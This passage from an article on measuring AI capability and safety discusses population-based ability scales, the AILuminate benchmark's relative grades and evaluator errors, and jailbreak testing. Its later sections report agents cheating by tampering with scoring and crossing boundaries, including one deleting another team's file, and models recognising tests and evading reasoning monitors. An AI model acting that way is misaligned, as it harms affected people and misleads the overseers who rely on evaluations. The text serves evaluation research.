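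None of these groups resembles the world population, so a language model has to estimate what percentage of all people would succeed. The prompt contains the question, a description of the people tested, their success rate and an instruction to account for differences in age, schooling, health and other factors, including how much people forget after leaving school. One PISA question, for example, gives a formula for a man's steps and asks for his walking speed. Its success rate was 19 percent, which would be level 0.7 with base 10. If the language model estimated that 5 percent of humanity could answer it, the level would be 1.3. The researchers used five language models and 27 wordings of the prompt.

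Nobody can check the estimates for humanity directly, so Romero and colleagues gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger people or one country, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. The simplest alternative is to assume that the whole group did as well as the subgroup.

| Test | Average error, no adjustment | Average error, language models | Correlation, no adjustment | Correlation, language models |
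|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 6.8 points | 3.0–4.3 points | 0.95 | 0.92–0.98 |
| PISA | not given | 8.7–11.2 points | not given | 0.76–0.83 |
| TIMSS | 12.9 points | 12.1–16.4 points | 0.83 | 0.53–0.71 |

The language models clearly helped on ICAR, where the best one cut the error by more than half. There is little sign that they improved the TIMSS estimates. Three of the five produced larger errors than no adjustment did, and all five had lower correlations, though the correlations are only roughly comparable because the figures without adjustment are averages over separate groups.

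The TIMSS correlation also varied by country. It was about 0.59 in a cluster of mostly Western countries that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in a cluster that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue that the method becomes less reliable as cultural distance grows, rather than being unreliable at random. Even if they are right, most people live outside the Western countries where it works best.

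Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of a few percentage points can also change the level substantially when the true share is small. Estimating a true share of 2 percent as 5 percent lowers the level from 1.7 to 1.3, while estimating 50 percent as 53 percent barely changes it.

Extrapolating from test-takers to humanity is a much larger step than extrapolating from a subgroup to everyone tested, and the language models' estimates for humanity differ. On TIMSS, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the pupils' success rates by 9 percentage points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45. Suppose half of the pupils answer a question correctly and the estimates for humanity are lower by these amounts. DeepSeek's estimate of 41 percent would put the question at level 0.4, while another model's estimate of 7 percent would put it at about 1.2.

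### A different base for each capability

If the original ADeLe levels were right, each step up a rubric would divide the share of people who succeed by 10. Romero and colleagues tested this by plotting the rubric level against the logarithm of the estimated share for each capability and fitting a straight line. The slope of the line gives the base, which is the factor by which the share falls with each level.

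| Capability or demand | Fitted base | Success share after one step up |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 32 | 3% of the previous share |
| Attention | 17 | 6% |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 15% |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 20% |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.2 | 32% |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 57% |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 63% |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 79% |

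These differences change what a model's level means. With base 10, Llama's 4.3 in natural science would correspond to tasks that one person in 20,000 can do, but with the fitted base for knowledge, it would be about one in 1,100. Neither figure means that Llama is as good as the best person in a group of that size. The people who can answer a hard chemistry question are often different from those who can answer a hard biology question, so a model that answers half of the hard questions in both subjects may know more than any of them.

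The fits are uncertain. Each line goes through at most a handful of averages, which come from the language models' estimates. For understanding other minds, the line slopes the wrong way, so tasks with higher ratings appear easier for people. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples.

Changing the base also corrects only the spacing between levels. With a base of 1.26 for spatial reasoning, the formula implies that half of humanity can do a task at level 3. But the fitted line puts the share at about 2 percent, because even low-rated spatial questions had low estimated success rates. Matching the rubric to the population requires shifting the scale as well as changing its spacing, as it did for raw CT readings.

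### Why use humanity as the reference

Romero and colleagues argue mainly that the usual human baselines are worse than levels based on the world population. They cite a review by Wei and colleagues that found small convenience samples, missing error estimates, and people and models answering different sets of questions. A benchmark's "human level" may come from graduate students or online workers, and it becomes useless when a harder benchmark replaces that one. A level based on the world population could apply to any benchmark whose questions someone has rated, and it would not treat "average" or "expert" as a single point. Groups such as doctors or schoolchildren could still have their own positions on the scale.

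The other alternative is to define the scale by a pool of AI models. The ADeLe Team, which has an interest in its own method, points out that these pools change every few months. Human abilities change much more slowly. Studies that analyze differences between models statistically to identify separate abilities have found one, two or three. These methods can't detect an ability that every model has or every model lacks, because it produces no differences.

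The world population still changes. If better schooling raised the share of people who could do a task from 2 to 4 percent, the task's level would fall from 1.7 to 1.4, and an unchanged model would seem less capable. Fixing the date would solve this, and the published prompt specifies people alive in 2025, but nobody has measured that population's abilities.

Romero and colleagues respond to the charge that the method is circular by comparing it to defining a unit of length by the average human foot and then using the unit to measure feet. The comparison supports using people as the reference, but not using language models to estimate how many people succeed. Measuring feet doesn't require estimates from the objects the unit will later measure, but this method relies on language models, which the scale will also measure. If language models underestimate how many people can do a task, the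 task's level rises, and so does the apparent ability of every AI system that can do it. Replacing the language model could also change the whole scale.

This problem is less serious for task ratings, because people can check them. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation, −0.06 on average, between GPT-4o's disagreements with human raters and its failures on the same questions. No similar check exists for the estimates of what humanity can do.

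### Tasks that no human can do

If nobody can do a task, p is zero and −log_B(p) is infinite. The scale cannot rank two such tasks, even if one is far harder for AI. With about 8 billion people alive, the smallest share above zero is one in 8 billion, or level 9.9 in base 10. The artificial data point at level 20 would represent a task that one person in 10^20 can do, so no real population could define it.

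Success rates can be measured directly only up to a much lower level. At level 5 with base 10, one person in 100,000 succeeds, and about 37 percent of random samples of 100,000 people would contain nobody who could do the task. Zhou and colleagues suggest a second rubric for levels 5 to 10 and above, to be used only for tasks already rated 5+. Raters could use it to rank very hard tasks, but success rates could not confirm that its steps were the right size.

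A very small share doesn't necessarily mean that a task is hard for a machine. Nobody can multiply two 50-digit numbers in their head in one second, but a cheap computer can multiply them in that time. A team might also spend ten years solving a research problem that nobody could solve under exam conditions. The formula gives both tasks an infinite level.

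## AILuminate: safety grades relative to a reference system

AILuminate is a safety benchmark that measures how often chatbots give harmful answers, whereas a scale based on the share of humanity that can do a task measures what an AI system is able to do. AILuminate grades each chatbot by comparing it with small AI models that anyone can download. MLCommons, an industry nonprofit that grew out of a project for testing the speed of machine-learning hardware, launched the benchmark with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation in December 2024.

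### From prompts to a grade

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the official test, which sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. Some prompts are open requests for harmful help, and others use simple tricks, such as falsely claiming that the user is a safety researcher. None imitate an expert attacker who adapts to the chatbot's replies. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train on them.

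A group of AI models, called the evaluator, then checks each response against a set of written rules. For example, a response may describe a violent crime but must not encourage or help anyone commit one. The score S is the percentage of responses that break the rules, so 120 rule-breaking responses out of 12,000 give a score of 1 percent.

This score has a true zero, which means no violations, so one reference is enough to set the unit. AILuminate divides the chatbot's score by the score of a reference system:

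S* = S_system / S_reference

The table shows how S and S* become grades. The last column gives the English results from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

| Grade | Requirement | English results |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less | None |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | 4 systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 8 systems, including GPT-4o |
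| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 2 systems, including Mistral Large |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 1 system, OLMo 7b |

Only the Excellent grade has an absolute limit, of 12 violations in the whole test. Mistral Large rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons tested it with an output filter, so a grade applies to the whole system, not just the model.

The overall score counts all violations equally, so legal advice without a disclaimer counts as much as help with a chemical weapon. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard. The rules for medical, legal, financial and election advice don't cover accuracy, so wrong medical advice can pass if it comes with a disclaimer.

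### How MLCommons chooses the reference

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring freely downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. If the two models score 0.6 and 1.0 percent, the reference is 1.0 percent. This guarantees that at least two freely available models get Good or better. MLCommons repeats the comparison for each hazard, so the reference can combine results from both models.

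Taking the worse score makes the grades much more lenient. Gemma 2 9b, one of the small open models, got Very Good in English, so its score was at most half the reference score. If MLCommons had used the best small model as the reference, every system's S* would have at least doubled. A system that matched the actual reference would have been graded Fair or even Poor instead of Good.

Open models have an advantage as references because anyone can keep a copy, whereas a company can withdraw a private model, such as the two that anchor the Epoch index. But outsiders still can't reproduce the reference score, because the official prompts and evaluator details are secret.

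A small model can also get a low score because it didn't understand the question. In a pilot study with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open systems were "safe by accident" for this reason. For a later benchmark, MLCommons chose a reference system that also performed well on ordinary tasks, which should reduce the problem.

### A standard that moves

Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone. A chatbot with a score of 1.2 percent would have an S* of 1.2 and a grade of Good against a reference of 1.0 percent. If better small models later lowered the reference to 0.6 percent, the same chatbot's S* would rise to 2.0 and its grade would drop to Fair.

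A moving standard is useful to someone choosing a chatbot, who wants to know how it compares with the current alternatives. If the reference stayed at its 2024 level while chatbots improved, nearly all of them might eventually get the same high grade, and the grades would no longer help anyone choose. The standard is also realistic because small free models have already met it, so a large company can hardly argue that meeting it is technically impossible.

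The main objection is that people may read the grade as a measure of danger. The chatbot at 1.2 percent gives as many harmful answers when its grade is Fair as it did when its grade was Good. An employer that accepts only chatbots graded Good or better would at first allow scores below 1.5 percent and later only scores below 0.9 percent, without changing its rule. The grades also can't show whether chatbots in general are becoming safer. If every system, including the reference, halved its violations, every S* would stay the same.

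A relative grade can also hide a high absolute rate of flagged responses. MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* gives the cutoffs for each hazard as percentages. Dividing the boundary between Good and Fair by 1.5 gives the reference score, which is 9.8 percent for hate and 30.1 percent for weapons of mass destruction. A chatbot could get Good on weapons even if the evaluator flagged 45 percent of its responses, though some of those flags are probably mistakes.

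The absolute and relative grades would eventually conflict too. If the reference system had a violation rate of 0.05 percent, a chatbot at 0.1 percent would qualify as Excellent despite violating twice as often. Current systems are a long way from this point.

MLCommons partly addresses the changing standard with version numbers, and companies that publish results from a retired version must call them obsolete. Quoting the chatbot's score and the reference score beside the grade would help more by letting readers compare results from different years, but only if the prompts and the evaluator had stayed the same.

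### Whether evaluator errors cancel out

Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They designed the evaluator to miss as few harmful responses as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. They argue that this affects the grades much less because the reference score has the same bias.

Some algebra shows how far this is true. Let v be the true share of harmful responses, m the share of harmful responses that the evaluator misses, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The measured score is

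S = v × (1 − m) + (1 − v) × f = f + (1 − m − f) × v

The errors multiply the true rate by (1 − m − f) and then add f, as a CT scanner's errors scale and shift its readings. Dividing by the reference score can remove a scaling factor but not an added constant.

Suppose a chatbot's true rate of harmful responses is 0.5 percent, the reference's is 1.0 percent, and the evaluator catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones. The measured rates are 0.5 + 0.995 = 1.495 percent for the chatbot and 1.0 + 0.99 = 1.99 percent for the reference. S* is then 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the chatbot gets a grade of Good instead of Very Good.

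| True rates (chatbot, reference) | Evaluator error | True S* | Measured S* | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 1.0% | Flags 1% of safe responses | 0.5 | 0.75 | Very Good becomes Good |
| 4.0%, 1.0% | Flags 1% of safe responses | 4.0 | 2.5 | Poor becomes Fair |
| 10%, 20% | Flags 1% of safe responses | 0.5 | 0.52 | Very Good narrowly becomes Good |
| 0.5%, 1.0% | Misses 20% of harmful responses | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

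An overly cautious evaluator flags some safe responses as unsafe, which moves every ratio toward 1. This makes good chatbots look worse and can improve the grades of bad ones, including the most dangerous.

The errors cancel exactly if the evaluator never flags a safe response and misses the same share of harmful ones for both systems. They nearly cancel if false flags are rare compared with real violations, as in the third row. In either case, the evaluator's error rates must be the same for both systems. If the chatbot and the reference both have a true violation rate of 1 percent, but the evaluator wrongly flags 2 percent of the chatbot's safe responses and only 0.5 percent of the reference's, S* is 2.0 and the chatbot gets Fair.

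False flags don't cancel out at all for the Excellent grade, because it doesn't use the reference. At the same false-flag rate of 1 percent, a perfectly safe chatbot would score 1 percent, ten times the limit. This may be part of why no system has earned the grade.

CT corrects for a shift by using a second reference material, air. The equivalent here would be a system that never gives a harmful answer, whose score would be f. Subtracting that score from both measurements in the first row gives (1.495 − 1) / (1.99 − 1) = 0.5, which is correct. A program that always refuses would be easy to build, but the evaluator would probably make fewer mistakes on its stock refusals than on long answers that come close to breaking a rule, so the program would not be commutable with real chatbots. It would be safer to have people check a sample of responses from each system and estimate the evaluator's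 errors separately.

### Later versions and results

Version 1.1 added French, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (February 2025). Gemma 2 9b got Very Good in English but Good in French, while Mistral Large with its filter got Good in English and Very Good in French. The prompts and the reference score can both differ between languages, so the grades alone don't show whether either system is less safe in one language than in the other. A Chinese trial version rated three of 15 unnamed systems Very Good, ten Good and two Fair.

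In June 2026, MLCommons still listed the safety benchmark as version 1.0. The English results above are for models from 2024, so they are little help in choosing among current ones. MLCommons says it left systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA out of the French results because the companies prohibited testing or asked it to omit their results.

A newer benchmark tests resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) gave 39 unnamed open models 1,200 ordinary prompts and then altered versions of them. The average share of flagged responses rose from 20 to 40 percent, and 35 models got a lower grade. The cutoffs in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* imply a reference score of about 15.4 percent.

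Goel and colleagues graded both sets of responses with the same evaluator and reference, so within their study they can measure resilience "without changing the yardstick", as they write. But the original benchmark used a different evaluator and a different reference, so a Good from the new study is not equivalent to a Good from 2024.

They also published the new evaluator's error rates. On a test set of 921 items altered with the jailbreak techniques, it missed 17.1 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 29.7 percent of safe ones. At that rate, it would flag 29.7 percent of responses from a model that resisted every jailbreak, which is above the 23.1 percent limit for Good. Yet at least two models got Good under attack. The evaluator must have flagged their safe responses less often, either because its error rate varies between models or because the test set was unusually hard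 to judge.

Goel and colleagues call their grading "noise-compensating" and think it can produce meaningful grades despite these errors. The two Good grades give reason to doubt this, since compensation depends on the errors being similar for each system and the reference. MLCommons itself says the error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Safety can also be measured without a reference system. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

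Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8 percent. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

If Gray Swan used AILuminate's ratios with Neon as the reference, Hydrogen would have an S* of 2.3 and get a grade of Fair. With Hydrogen as the reference, Hydrogen would get Good and Neon would get Very Good. Publishing the rates lets readers make whichever comparison they need, and a model's rate does not change when another company releases a better model.

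The rates still depend on the scenarios, and harder ones could raise them all. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent on Gray Swan's tasks does not mean that it cheats in 0.8 percent of its everyday work.

Measured cheating rates also depend on how well the tester detects cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI revised the monitor to reduce false alarms, then checked how many known examples of cheating it missed. Because the monitor may miss some cheating, AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

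### Models that recognize a test

Water attenuates X-rays the same way whether or not the scanner is being calibrated, but an AI model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in normal use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) lists among the report's findings that some models can tell tests from real use and change their behavior accordingly.

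OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reviewed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes awareness harder to detect. Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, which may reflect real improvement, recognition of the tests, or both, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

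Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 3 percent of prompts in normal use but only 0.5 percent when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of the test prompts, its measured rate of harmful answers is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.0 percent. If a newer version recognizes all of them, the measured rate halves to 0.5 percent, although the chatbot is no safer in normal use.

A reference system would correct for this only if its score fell by the same proportion. AILuminate's references are small open models, which are probably worse at recognizing tests than the strongest private models. If so, dividing by their score would leave most of the distortion in place.

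Models recognizing that they are being tested is probably a less serious problem for AILuminate's simplest prompts than for agent tests. A blunt request for a bomb recipe looks much the same in a test as in real use, whereas an invented workplace can contain many clues that it isn't real. AILuminate's rules against gaming the test forbid developers to train a system to refuse questions just because they fall under the listed hazards, or to advertise a result for a system whose settings differ from those in the test. These rules don't prevent a model from learning on its own to recognize a test.

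### Measurement error at a risk threshold

Measurement error matters most when a score decides what happens to a system. Song and colleagues describe risk thresholds as levels of risk that require a specific response, such as new safeguards. Ghosh and colleagues want their overall grade to help people answer questions such as "Should I release this system?", and Goel and colleagues suggest using the grades to set conditions for release. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that companies' own safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

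Suppose a company will release a chatbot only if at most 1 percent of its answers are harmful. The evaluator catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags between 0.5 and 1 percent of safe ones, and it flags 1.8 percent of the chatbot's answers overall. If the false-flag rate is 0.5 percent, about 1.3 percent of the answers are harmful and the company should hold the chatbot back. If the false-flag rate is 1 percent, about 0.8 percent are harmful and the company can release the chatbot.

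To be safe, the company has to assume the smaller error and reject any chatbot that scores above about 1.5 percent, including some that are safe enough. If people checked more of the evaluator's decisions and found the error was 1 percent, the company could accept scores up to about 2 percent without allowing any more harm. As with the 10 HU cutoff for adrenal masses, the correction changes the decision only for systems near the limit.

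A better evaluator can't remove the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of prompts. If a chatbot gives no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts about weapons, its true rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, it would give 3,000 harmful answers to a million similar requests, and even one could be too many if it concerned weapons of mass destruction.
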